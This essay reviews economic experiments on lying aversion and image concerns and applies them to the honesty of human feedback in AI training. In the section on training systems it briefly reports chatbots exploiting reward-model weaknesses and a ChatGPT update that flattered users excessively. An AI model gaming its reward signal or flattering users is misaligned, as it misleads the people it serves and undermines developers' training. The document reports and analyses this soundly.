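# Lying aversion, guilt and the honesty of human feedback to AI

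## How economists measure lying, and how human feedback trains AI

Lying aversion is the reluctance to say something false even when the lie would benefit the speaker and nobody could punish it. Experimental economists have measured it for two decades by giving people private information, paying them according to what they report, and comparing the reports with the truth or with what chance alone would produce. Developers of AI systems also depend on private information. They ask people which of two answers is better, or whether a reply was good, and train their systems on the responses. Often only the person responding knows whether the response is sincere. How well the experiments on lying predict that sincerity is an open question.

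### The self-interest benchmark

A shopkeeper declaring income, a doctor stating a diagnosis and an expert giving advice all know something their audience does not, and each may profit by misstating it. According to *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016), economists assumed for decades that such people care only about their own material payoff. Under this assumption, a person whose lie cannot be detected gives whichever report pays best, whether or not it is true, and a person who might be caught lies whenever the gain exceeds the expected punishment.

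Under this assumption, if everyone faces the same payments and no risk, everyone makes the same report, and a listener learns nothing from it. Few groups in the laboratory behave this way, but the prediction is so precise that departures from it are easy to measure.

### The die-roll task

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) introduced the most widely used test in *Lies in Disguise*. Between 2004 and 2007, they gave six-sided dice to students in Zurich at the end of other experiments. Each student rolled the die in private, memorised the first roll and entered it on a computer. A roll of 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs (a franc was then worth about 80 US cents), and a 6 earned nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and told the students to roll several times, ostensibly to check that the die was fair, so that the number left showing would not reveal the first roll.

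Purely self-interested students would all report a 5, while about 16.7% of honest students would report each number. Of the 389 students who took part for the first time, 35.0% reported a 5 and 6.4% reported a 6, which paid nothing.

A fair die should have given about 65 of the 389 students a 5, but 136 reported one. Chance cannot plausibly produce a gap that large, so some students lied, though nobody can tell which ones. If everyone who rolled a 5 reported it, roughly 65 of the 136 reports were true and 71 were false, so a student who reported a 5 was about as likely to be honest as not.

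Estimating how many people are honest or dishonest takes more assumptions than estimating how many reports are false. Let m be the share of students who would report a 5 whatever they rolled, and suppose that everyone else reports a 5 only after rolling one. Then m + (1 − m)/6 = 0.35, which gives m = 22%. That figure is an upper limit, because some of the surplus 5s may come from people who lie after certain rolls and not after others. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate the share of honest people from the reported 6s. Nobody gains by falsely reporting a 6, and honest people roll one a sixth of the time, so the 6.4% who reported it suggest that 6 × 6.4%, or about 39%, are honest whatever they roll. This too is an upper limit if anyone claimed a 6 without rolling it. Abeler and colleagues write that, without further assumptions, the task can show only how much money the group gave up, not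 how many people lied or by how much.

Hugh-Jones (2019), in *True lies*, sets out the general arithmetic. If R people out of N report the good outcome, and the bad outcome has probability P, the estimated share of people who would lie on seeing the bad outcome is

(R/N − (1 − P)) / P.

If 80 people in 100 report heads on a fair coin, the estimated share of liars is 60%. The formula is unreliable in small groups, where luck matters more. If only one person in three reports heads, the estimate is negative. Even medium-sized samples leave a lot of uncertainty. In one die-roll study, 57 of 98 people reported the best face, and Hugh-Jones calculates that the share of liars could be anywhere from 38% to 61%. A coin-toss experiment on 100 people would detect lying in a population with 10% liars only about one time in five.

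Repeating the task gives researchers some information about whether an individual lied. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond note, on a website with the data behind the published version of their paper, that someone who reports the winning side of a coin in every one of many rounds is almost certainly lying. Researchers can't tell whether someone lied if they report the winning side only slightly more often than expected by chance.

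### The sender-receiver game

In the die-roll task, a lie usually comes at the experimenter's expense. In Uri Gneezy's sender-receiver game, published in 2005, it comes at another participant's expense. In *Deception through telling the truth?!*, Sutter (2007) ran the game with 285 pairs in Jena. Only the sender knows what options A and B would pay each player. The sender must tell the receiver either that A will earn the receiver more than B or that B will earn the receiver more than A. The receiver then picks an option, which sets both players' payoffs. Afterwards the receiver learns only their own payoff from that option, so they never find out what the sender's payoffs were or whether the message was true.

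Sutter used three sets of payoffs from Gneezy. In each set, the sender earns more from option B and the receiver earns more from option A, but the sizes of the sender's gain and the receiver's loss under option B vary.

| Version | Option A: sender / receiver | Option B: sender / receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Small gain, small harm | €5 / €6 | €6 / €5 |
| Small gain, large harm | €5 / €15 | €6 / €5 |
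| Large gain, large harm | €5 / €15 | €15 / €5 |

Here the researcher knows the truth and can identify every false message, but cannot see the sender's intent. A sender who expects the receiver to distrust the message can send the true one in the hope that the receiver will do the opposite. Sutter asked senders what they expected, found many who did this, and argued for counting them as deceivers.

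*Measuring lying aversion* (Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra-Garcia, 2013) uses a game designed to avoid both difficulties. The sender sees a number from 1 to 6 and reports a number r to the receiver. The sender earns 10 + 2r whatever the receiver does, so the sender has no need to guess how the receiver will respond. The receiver earns 10 by following a true message, nothing by following a false one, and 3 by ignoring the message. The researcher can therefore identify every lie, and each lie could harm the receiver. Gneezy and colleagues acknowledge a drawback, which is that participants cannot hide their conduct from the experimenter and may behave better for that reason. No single design can both keep participants' conduct private and let the researcher know for certain who lied.

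### From comparisons to a trained system

A chatbot begins as a language model that developers train to predict text and then to imitate answers written by people. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey the stage that usually follows. Annotators, whom companies pay to label, compare or write training material, read a prompt with two answers and mark the better one. In an example from the survey, one model answered "Jacob Zuma" when asked who the president of South Africa is. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the annotator preferred that answer.

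Developers use a collection of such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that assigns each answer a number r. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

Two answers with equal rewards should each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 should win 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 should win 88% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding 10 to every reward would change no prediction. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and training can otherwise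 push the chatbot to exploit the reward model's weaknesses without giving better answers.

Inaccurate reports at the first of these steps carry through to the last, because the fitting procedure treats accurate and inaccurate clicks alike. Suppose 90% of attentive annotators would choose answer A over answer B, which implies a reward lead of about 2.2 for A. If a fifth of the annotators click at random, A's share drops to 82% and its lead to 1.5. If that fifth always choose B because they want the system to answer that way, A's share drops to 72% and its lead to 0.9.

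Developers now train models on users' reactions as well as annotators' comparisons. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta to predict when users would put a heart on a reply. Users did this for about 0.1% of messages, and some of the feedback was adversarial. The team combined this model with two others, for helpfulness and safety, that were trained on annotators' judgements. The version that gave hearts the most weight raised their frequency by 28%, but heavy optimisation also produced replies ending in phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in its April 2025 update of ChatGPT, which flattered users so much that the company withdrew it. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the update's changes weakened the primary reward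 signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Companies also buy more elaborate judgements. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, found that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real users' prompts, summarise what each user seems to want, then rate and critique several replies. Other projects ask professionals to define good work in their own field. No program can test the quality of a financial analysis or advertising copy in the way it can test whether code runs. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes a project in which several hundred people working through the data company Mercor wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria for an ideal answer. Each task took hours, and reviewers later checked the results.

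### What each party stands to gain or lose

An annotator's stake is mostly pay and continued work. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), from the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, listed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with $35 to $150 typical, but advertised rates do not show how many hours people get. One writer in the 凤凰网 article lost her project without warning within days of starting. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the workforce includes laid-off professionals and underemployed writers. People in that position have reason to work fast and to please reviewers, but annotators rarely gain anything from one answer beating another. Specialists may be an exception. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes white-collar professionals whom start-ups pay to teach their jobs to AI models. A person in that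 role could lose by teaching well, though one grader among hundreds has little power to prevent that loss.

Evaluators, the people or organisations who judge the quality or safety of someone else's work, have more to lose from a particular verdict. They can lose a working relationship, future access or the next commission if their report is harsh, and their reputation if it is lenient and the product later fails.

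Users usually receive no payment for a rating and face no penalty for a careless one. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which argues for a different method, notes that the ordinary safeguards for paid work, such as contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers, are infeasible with anonymous users. Users can gain a system that suits them better, but for most that is a remote benefit from a single click.

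### Four ways for feedback to go wrong

Suppose a rater must compare two replies, one blunt and one flattering, to someone who wants criticism of a business plan. The rater may save effort by skimming both and picking the longer one, instead of reading carefully enough to form a judgement. This choice still misleads, because it implies a comparison that the rater never made, but the rater isn't trying to promote any particular falsehood.

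A second rater might read every word and have no view on how blunt such a reply should be, but still choose an answer because the form requires one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is common in judgements about values, and cite sixty years of behavioural research on people who answer questions without holding an opinion. Lying aversion can't affect this rater's answer, because the rater has no private opinion to misreport.

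Softening a judgement involves a lie. An evaluator who thinks a reply is poor, but knows the team that built the system, may call the reply adequate. That rating falls between the evaluator's real opinion and the most comfortable answer, much as a participant in a die-roll experiment might roll a 1 and report a 4.

Strategic feedback also starts from a real preference, but the rater chooses the report for its effect on training. Someone who slightly favours bluntness may mark the blunt reply as far better to make future versions of the AI blunter. Under the assumptions of *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), a participant whose feedback carries weight in the standard training method does better by overstating almost any true preference. In economic terms, the method is not strategyproof, meaning that people can gain by misreporting.

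The same recorded click could come from any of these raters, and economists' lab methods give limited help in telling them apart. The die-roll task exposes lying because we know that a fair die shows each face one sixth of the time. We have no comparable figure for the share of people who ought to prefer a blunt reply. If 70% choose the flattering one, they may like flattery, or they may be in a hurry.

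There is no settled account of what makes an annotator's report true. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. If they extend the designers' own judgement, a true report is the one the designers would have given, and the designers can check a sample. If they supply evidence about a fact, such as who is president of South Africa, a true report matches that fact. If they have the authority to decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the public, a true report is whatever they sincerely want, and no outside record can confirm it. Economists have devised payment schemes for such cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions Bayesian truth serum and related methods, which can encourage truthful answers when nobody can immediately observe the right one. These methods change the incentive to be sincere, but the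 developer still has no independent record, such as a die roll, to check the answers against.

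## The view that lying is costly in itself, and so is looking like a liar

A common explanation for honesty in the die-roll task is that people dislike both lying itself (the lying cost) and looking like a liar (the image cost). The image cost grows with the suspicion that a report arouses. People who strongly dislike lying tell the truth even when they roll the die alone. Those who mind lying less but care strongly about their image may lie, but they have reason to pick a believable lie.

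If both costs are real, AI developers can expect some sincerity from raters whose opinions nobody can check. They should also expect some insincere ratings to be mild distortions, which are harder to spot than extreme ones.

### Partial lying in Zurich

The Zurich students who took part in Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's experiment for the first time reported these payoffs:

| Payoff reported (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
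|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 389 students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Expected share if all are honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that about 39% of the students were honest and about 20% were full liars, who reported a 5 whatever they rolled. About another 20% were partial liars, who misreported to earn more but did not claim the highest payoff. These estimates are rough, and they leave about a fifth of the students unclassified.

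The clearest sign of partial lying is the number of 4s reported. Chance would have produced about 65, but 106 students reported a 4, so roughly 41 or more of them had rolled something else. Each of those students could have claimed a 5 and earned one franc more, with no risk of being caught.

To test whether students claimed less than the maximum because they didn't want to seem greedy, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi offered 34 other students a payment for the same questionnaire but gave them no die. These students chose an amount from 0 to 5 francs. Twenty-nine took 5 francs, four took 4 and one took 1. Not wanting to seem greedy may therefore explain some of the 4s in the main experiment, but it can't explain why 85% of students took the full 5 francs without a die and only 35% claimed it with one. The students with a die had a true answer to report, and most of them were reluctant to depart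 from it or to look as if they had.

Another 60 people read the instructions and guessed what earlier participants had reported, earning more for accurate guesses. The 41 who had never done the task expected, on average, that 28% would report a 5 and 17% would report a 4, which is about the rate chance would produce. A 5 therefore looked suspicious to them but a 4 didn't, so reporting a false 4 was a good way to hide a lie, at least from people who didn't know how common 4s were. The other 19, who had done the task before, expected 48% and 23%.

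Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi argue that a simple lying cost, which depends only on how much a person gains, could not produce so many 4s. Some people with such a cost would lie whenever the gain was large enough, and would then report a 5. Others would overstate by a fixed amount. Someone who always adds two francs reports a 4 only after rolling a 2, which happens one time in six, so a group of such people would report no more 4s than an honest group. Abeler and colleagues later showed that a more flexible cost can produce the extra 4s if one part is the same for every lie and another rises faster and faster as the lie gets bigger. The excess of 4s therefore suggests, but does not prove, that people care about their image.

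### Ninety studies

Abeler and colleagues gathered results from 90 studies that used the die-roll task or similar ones, such as coin tosses. The data cover 44,390 people in 47 countries. A little over half were students, and the others included children, bankers and nuns.

Abeler and colleagues compared tasks with different payments by putting every report on a scale from −1 (the lowest payoff) to +1 (the highest), with 0 as the average payoff from honest reporting. The average report was 0.234. In a task that pays between nothing and a dollar, people would average 50 cents if everyone were honest and a dollar if everyone lied fully. The participants' average report corresponds to about 62 cents, so they gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

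Other patterns count against a simple split in which a quarter of people always lie fully and the rest never do, although that average alone would fit one. In almost every experiment with six outcomes, more people claimed the second-highest outcome than chance would predict. Where participants reported a long series of coin tosses, Abeler and colleagues found that fewer than 1 in 20 claimed the winning side every time. No country's average was much above 0.5, and payments up to 500 times larger barely changed the results.

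The evidence on repetition is mixed. In Zurich, 111 students took part in two separate sessions, and the share who reported a 4 or 5 rose from 52% in the first to 77% in the second. Some seem to have been honest both times, since the 25 who reported 3 or less in the second session had first reports spread almost evenly over the six numbers, as honest reports would be. Across the 90 studies, however, repetition was associated with slightly lower reports. Most of that evidence comes from people who made many reports in one experiment, which is closer to an annotator's working day than a return visit is.

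### Payoff minus two costs

A simple formula combines the two costs:

value of a report = payoff − c − w × s.

Here c is the lying cost, which applies only if the report is false. The image weight w is how much the person cares about looking honest, and s is the chance, as an observer would judge it, that the report is a lie.

Suppose a woman rolls a 2 on a die and is paid, in dollars, whatever number she reports. Her lying cost is 1 and her image weight is 4. She thinks an observer would see a 50% chance that a reported 6 is a lie, a 10% chance for a 5 and no chance for a 2.

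| Report | Payoff | Lying cost | Image cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | 2 | 0 | 4 × 0 = 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 3 |

She reports a 5 because a 6 would pay only a dollar more, and the extra suspicion would cost her 1.60. If her image weight were 1, she would report the 6. If her lying cost were 5, she would report the 2 however little she cared about her image, because even a 6 that nobody doubted would be worth only 1 to her. The same formula can describe honest people, partial liars and full liars.

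This view also has the odd implication that some people would lie, at a financial loss, to avoid looking like liars. An honest 6 looks the same as a false one, so people who report a 6 honestly bear an image cost too. Suppose someone with a lying cost of 1 and an image weight of 6 rolls a 6. Reporting it is worth 6 − 3 = 3, while falsely reporting a 5 is worth 5 − 1 − 0.6 = 3.4, so this person would report the 5.

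The example treats suspicion as fixed, but in practice it depends on what other people report. If everyone who wanted a believable lie chose 5, a 5 would soon stop being believable. Theorists therefore look for a stable pattern, in which each person makes the best report given the suspicion it will raise, and the suspicion of each number matches the true share of liars among those who report it. Khalmetski and Sliwka (2019), in *Disguising Lies*, found that in such a pattern people with little aversion to lying spread their lies at random over several of the highest numbers. This range is wider when people care more about their image and narrower when they are more averse to lying.

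*Lies in Disguise – A Theoretical Analysis of Cheating* (Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg, 2016) describes the image cost differently. It assumes that people care how much others think they have overstated, so looking like someone who turned a 1 into a 5 is worse than looking like someone who turned a 3 into a 4. This version also fits the Zurich results.

Abeler and colleagues applied the simple formula to a die roll that pays 1 to 6, with a lying cost of 3 for everyone and image weights spread evenly from 0 to 12. It predicts that 27% of people will report a 6, 20% a 5 and only 7% a 1. These shares are close to the average across the studies. Removing the image cost worsened the fit, and removing the lying cost made it very poor. Because they chose the cost and weights to match the data, the close fit shows only that a formula this simple is adequate.

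The Zurich experiment included a rough test of the formula, though its designers had a different theory in mind. If a 4 pays nearly as much as a 5, more people should report a 4 instead of a 5. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi raised the payment for a 4 to 4.90 francs, 30% of students reported a 4, compared with 24% under the usual payments, and the share who reported a 5 fell from 42% to 32%. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but the difference between the two sets of reports could be due to chance.

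### How new experiments ruled out rival explanations

Many other theories could also explain the results of the 90 studies. Abeler and colleagues formalised the explanations they found in the literature and checked each against the data. Some failed immediately, such as the theory that people care about looking honest but do not mind lying itself. If that were true, everyone in a group would often give the same report, which no group does. Eleven models fit the data, including some in which people dislike inequality, want to avoid looking greedy or copy what others do. The team then ran new experiments with 1,610 students in Nottingham and Oxford to test situations in which these models predict different behaviour.

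One experiment varied how likely students were to draw the higher of two payments. Each student put 50 chips marked 4 or 10 in an envelope, drew one in private and was asked to write its number on a payment sheet. Students were paid the number they wrote, in pounds. For one group, 5 of the 50 chips were 10s, and for the other, 30 were. The researchers recruited 146 students for the first group and 328 for the second, so that about 131 in each would be expected to draw a 4. In the first group 80 students reported a 4, and in the second 43 did. If nobody who drew a 10 reported a 4, then about 39% of the students who drew a 4 lied in the first group and about 67% in the second.

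An aversion to looking like a liar can explain this difference. An aversion to lying alone cannot, because turning a 4 into a 10 is the same lie in both groups. In the first group, students should have drawn about 15 real 10s but reported 66, so about 77% of the reported 10s were false. In the second, they should have drawn about 197 but reported 285, so about 31% were false. A student who drew a 4 in the second group could therefore claim a 10 and attract much less suspicion.

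Another experiment changed what students believed about other people's reports, to test whether people lie more when they think others do. All 340 students faced the version with few 10s. Beforehand, some imagined that 20% or 30% of participants had reported a 10, and others imagined 70% or 80%. When the researchers then asked what share of real participants had reported a 10, the first group guessed 41% on average and the second guessed 62%. Yet 49% of the second group reported a 10 themselves, compared with 55% of the first, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 15 percentage points or more, so a small tendency to copy others remains possible. A version of the copying model that Abeler and colleagues fitted to earlier data predicted a rise of 21 percentage points.

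In the last experiment, the payment was equally likely to be any whole number of pounds from 1 to 10. The draw was private for 155 students, as before. Another 133 drew on a computer that recorded the result, which made any lie visible. The students with recorded draws overstated their numbers much less, and none reported a number lower than the one they drew.

For tasks with two outcomes in the first two columns, and for a visible draw in the third, the main models make these predictions about how much people lie:

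| Explanation | A high payment becomes likelier | People expect more high reports from others | The experimenter can see the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying cost only | No change | No change | No change |
| Lying costs less when others lie | Less lying | More lying | No change |
| Dislike of inequality | No change | More lying | No change |
| Guilt about disappointing others | No change | More lying | No change |
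| Wish not to look greedy | No change | Could go either way | No change |
| Lying cost plus wish to look honest | More lying | Could go either way | Change |
| **Result** | **More lying** | **No clear change** | **Less lying** |

Only two of the eleven models are consistent with all the results. In both, people dislike lying and also care about looking honest. In one, they dislike being suspected of lying in this particular report. In the other, they want to be seen as someone who strongly dislikes lying.

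Guilt and concern for others do not fully explain honesty in this task, but they may still matter a great deal in other tasks. The researchers paid for every lie in these experiments, so we can learn little from the results about how much people would hold back from lying if another participant had to pay.

### When the experimenter can see the draw

Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, also compared visible and hidden draws, using a task similar to the die roll. The most common lie was to claim the highest number. Some participants told a smaller lie, and more did so when the experimenter could not see the draw.

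This may be because, under the formula, a 5 attracts less suspicion than a 6 when the draw is hidden, so a liar can look more honest by claiming a 5. When the experimenter can compare the report with the draw, they know for certain whether it is a lie, so a false 5 looks just as bad as a false 6 and pays less.

When the draw is visible, a 6 is worth 6 − 1 − 4 = 1 to the woman in the example and a 5 is worth 0, so she reports her 2 instead of telling a partial lie. Someone who cares a little less about image, with a weight of 2.8, also prefers a 5 (worth 3.72) to a 6 (worth 3.60) when the draw is hidden. When it is visible, a 6 is worth 2.20 to this person, which is more than the 2 they would get for honesty, so they switch from a partial lie to a full one and report a 6.

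Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel also made the highest number rarer, which made claims to have drawn it harder to believe. Participants then reported a wider range of lower numbers, as the image theory predicts (Fries 2024, *Signaling motives in lying games*).

Recording the draws doesn't eliminate partial lying. Among the Nottingham students who lied about recorded draws, about 40% claimed less than the maximum, whereas the simple formula predicts that none would. Some may have felt that a bigger lie was worse, or may have been reluctant to take all the money, as a few of the Zurich students who had no die were.

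#### Is it only fear of the experimenter?

A sceptic could say that students behave well in a laboratory because they fear the experimenters. They might worry about losing their payment or their place in future studies. The usual die-roll task makes it impossible to prove that an individual lied, but a nervous student might still think that reporting a 5 would count against them.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tested this by giving each student an envelope holding five one-franc coins. Students rolled a die in private, kept the coins they had "won" and sealed the rest in a second envelope. In one group of 140, students left the sealed envelope on their desks, where the experimenters could link it to them. In another group of 137, they dropped it into a box by the door, so nobody could learn who had taken what. In the anonymous group, 33% took all five coins and 24% took four. In the other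 group, 29% took all five and 29% took four. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Some students still lied partially even when no one could connect them with their reports.

The Nottingham experiment with recorded draws provides stronger evidence. Students chose their own seats while nobody was watching. Each found an envelope of ten one-pound coins on the desk, made the draw on the computer, took some coins and left without signing anything or meeting the experimenter again. The researchers could later see that the person at a certain desk had lied, but not who it was. The students had no punishment to fear, yet they lied less than students whose draws were hidden.

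Abeler and colleagues repeated the recorded draw with another 69 students, but without this anonymity. Somewhat fewer of them lied, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few students, a moderate effect of fear could have gone unnoticed.

The sceptic is right that some of the honesty depends on an audience. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi inferred from their envelopes that students cared little about the experimenter's opinion, and suggested that the students were protecting a favourable opinion of themselves. The Nottingham result suggests that an outside audience does matter, even when it can't identify the liar. The two findings are compatible if people mind somebody knowing that a lie took place, because anonymity in Zurich hid who had made each report but did not change how visible a lie was. That explanation also fits research on machine audiences. *Human vs. Algorithmic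 Auditors* (2025) describes weaker image concern as a leading explanation for people's greater dishonesty with such audiences. Neither experiment rules out a general wish to behave well for scientists, which a student could bring to any laboratory task.

### One suspicious report or a dishonest character

Abeler and colleagues could not tell whether people fear being suspected of lying in a particular report or want to seem honest in general. Fries works out when these two motives lead to different behaviour, using the example of a professor whose students write to say they are too ill to sit an exam.

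Both theories predict that when an illness is going round, each message claiming illness becomes more believable, so a healthy student can lie with less risk to their image. Now suppose more students have family emergencies, and some of them claim to be ill because the university accepts no other excuse. The professor may still think a message is false, but will think better of its sender, since a fairly honest person might lie in an emergency. This matters only to a student who cares what the professor thinks of their character.

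The theories make opposite predictions about what happens when a group gains some members who would almost never lie. A high report from the group becomes more believable, so people who care only about whether others suspect a report is false should lie more. People who care about their character should lie less, because a liar now compares badly with the new members.

In one experiment that Fries reviews, Feess and Kerzenmacher (2018) had participants toss a virtual coin and varied how many of those who got the losing side could claim the winning side. When more people could lie, a smaller proportion of them did, presumably because a winning report was less believable. That result supports an image cost but doesn't show which kind. In another experiment he reviews, Bašić and Quercia (2022) found that observers would be less willing to employ or lend money to someone who had reported a high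 roll, so people do treat these reports as evidence of character.

In experiments, telling participants how often others lied has usually had no average effect on lying. In some of them, though, people who had underestimated lying then lied more, and people who had overestimated it lied less. Fries argues that a concern about character can explain this, but a concern that one report looks suspicious cannot. Le Maux and colleagues (2021) found that such information affected people even when the experimenter could see every lie, so no report could be more believable than another. Participants who start with high and low estimates may also differ in other ways, which weakens this evidence. Abeler and colleagues make this criticism of one of the studies. Fries describes experiments that would distinguish the two theories more directly.

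The answer would help predict which raters worry about their image. Fries suggests that a concern about character is more likely when people expect to deal with the same audience again. That fits a contractor whose work goes to a regular reviewer much better than an anonymous user who clicks a thumbs-up.

How much people mind looking like a liar also seems to vary. In *Observability, Honesty, and the Social Image Costs of Lying*, Bosch-Rosa, Nosenzo and Neyse (2025) gave members of a German household survey two tasks in 2020, one in which lies were observable and one in which they were not. This let the researchers see how each person responded to exposure. Men and people who had lived in East Germany showed a stronger aversion to lying when it was observable.

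Other researchers have begun to study how organisations can use people's aversion to lying. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) considers an employer who needs private information from workers, some of whom would rather cooperate with one another than tell the truth. If the employer asks outright, a worker who is sufficiently averse to lying will answer truthfully. The paper also looks for rules that make misreporting less attractive to workers with no such aversion. The wording of the request matters because only a statement can be a lie. A rater who carelessly clicks "I read both answers and think this one is better" has said something false, whereas clicking "next" asserts nothing, so an aversion to lying gives the rater no reason to take care.

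## The view that people weigh what a lie does to others

In the die-roll experiments described so far, the money people gained by lying came from the researchers. A false report can also cost or earn another person money, and on this view people consider these effects before they lie. Economists say that people who care about others' payoffs have social preferences. If honesty depends heavily on these preferences, the sincerity of feedback to AI will depend on whom raters expect a false rating to hurt.

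### Gneezy's three sets of payoffs

Gneezy tested this in 2005 with the sender-receiver game, in which senders could gain at the receiver's expense by falsely recommending option B.

When a lie could earn the sender an extra dollar and cost the receiver a dollar, 36% of senders lied. When the sender's gain was still a dollar but the receiver's loss was $10, 17% lied. When both amounts were $10, 52% lied. An aversion to lying that is equally strong for every lie cannot explain the drop from 36% to 17% if senders otherwise care only about their own money, because the lie and the sender's potential gain were the same in both cases.

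Some of the honest senders may not have objected to lying but wanted the receiver to have the money. To test this, Gneezy gave other participants the same pairs of payoffs in a dictator game, in which one person chooses an option and the other has no say. Receivers had followed the sender's message about 80% of the time, so Gneezy gave each dictator's choice an 80% chance of taking effect. If people did not mind lying, the dictators should have chosen B about as often as the senders recommended it.

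| Gain from B to the person deciding | Loss to the other person | Lied to get B | Chose B openly | Lying rate as a share of choosing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% | 55% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% | 40% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | about 90% | about 58% |

In all three versions people were much less willing to take the money by lying than by choosing. Gneezy concluded that people care about others and also dislike lying. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception*, instead interpreted the differences in lying between the three versions as the result of guilt about disappointing the receiver.

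Not every study finds a gap between lying and choosing. Behnk and Reuben (2021), in *On Lies and Hard Truths*, compared senders' willingness to lie with their willingness to promote an outcome they knew was unfair without lying. Having to lie did not make senders less likely to behave unfairly, and it made them more likely to do so when they had social contact with receivers who knew enough to judge whether they had been treated unfairly. It is awkward to make an openly selfish recommendation to someone who can recognise it, and a lie helps the sender hide the selfishness.

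### Two kinds of people, or a sliding scale?

A small change to the earlier formula makes the disagreement over Gneezy's results easier to follow. Leave image aside, and suppose that a sender compares the lie with the truth as follows:

value of lying = own gain − a × other person's loss − c.

Here a is the weight the sender gives to each dollar the other person loses, and c is again the lying cost. Someone who chooses openly makes the same comparison without c.

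Suppose a man gives the other person's money a weight of 0.3 and has a lying cost of $1. If option B gains him $1 over option A and loses the other person $1, B is worth $1 − $0.30 = $0.70 more to him than A, so he would choose it openly but would not lie for it. If the other person would lose $10 instead, B is worth $1 − $3 = −$2 relative to A, and he doesn't want it. If both amounts are $10, B is worth $10 − $3 = $7 more than A, and he lies to get it.

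The formula is too simple in that it gives the other person's loss a constant weight. If the weight were constant, the same people who would take $1 at the cost of another person's $1 would take $10 at the cost of that person's $10. Yet 66% of the dictators chose B in the first case and about 90% in the second. Gneezy's formulation assumes that people become less sensitive to the other side's loss as the amounts grow, which would help to explain the difference.

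Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, argue that Gneezy's data fit an account in which some people never lie and everyone else lies whenever they prefer the outcome that the lie would bring. In the formula, c is prohibitive for some people and zero for the rest, so nobody is like the man with a lying cost of $1. Harm to the receiver matters only because it affects whether people want option B.

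If this account is right, the last column of the table should show roughly the same figure in every row, the share of people who are willing to lie at all. The figures are 55%, 40% and about 58%. Hurkens and Kartik found the data consistent with a constant share. The 40% looks low, but these figures are ratios of two estimates from different groups of people. In similar experiments of their own, Hurkens and Kartik again found an aversion to lying and could not reject the two-type account.

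These experiments did not reject the two-type account, but that does not confirm it, and experiments of this kind could miss a moderate, gradual response to a lie's consequences. The two-type account also has trouble explaining the die-roll results. Someone who lies whenever it pays should claim the highest number, but many people claimed the second highest. Concern for image could explain this, but the two-type account does not include it.

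The two accounts predict different effects of raising the reward for lying. Suppose that 90% of the people in a group would like a certain false report to succeed, and that half of the group never lie. According to Hurkens and Kartik, 45% will make the false report. Doubling the reward can add only people who are willing to lie but did not already want the outcome, so the figure cannot pass 50%. If aversion to lying is instead a matter of degree, many of the honest half may have been honest only because the reward was small, and doubling it could produce far more lies.

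Hurkens and Kartik's account would also make lying easier to forecast. A researcher would need to know only what share of people never lie and what share would choose the lie's outcome if they could get it without lying.

### White lies

A lie that hurts nobody should separate a dislike of lying from a concern for others. Erat and Gneezy (2012), in *White lies*, distinguish altruistic white lies, which help someone else at the liar's expense, from Pareto white lies, which help both. (Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.)

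In Erat and Gneezy's test of the Pareto white lie, the sender learned that a die had landed on 2 and sent the receiver a message naming a number. The receiver, who did not know the payoffs, then picked a number from 1 to 6. Both players were due $20 if the receiver picked 2 and $30 if the receiver picked anything else. A sender who expected to be believed could earn each of them an extra $10 by naming any other number, yet 35% of the 102 senders named 2. Erat and Gneezy took this as evidence of a pure aversion to lying, since a concern for payoffs gave these senders no reason to be honest.

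Senders were less willing to tell an altruistic white lie, which cost them a little and helped the receiver a lot, though a fair number did, women more often than men. *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* (Cartwright, Xue and Brown, 2020) reviews the experiments that used this game and puts the difference at around 20 to 30 percentage points.

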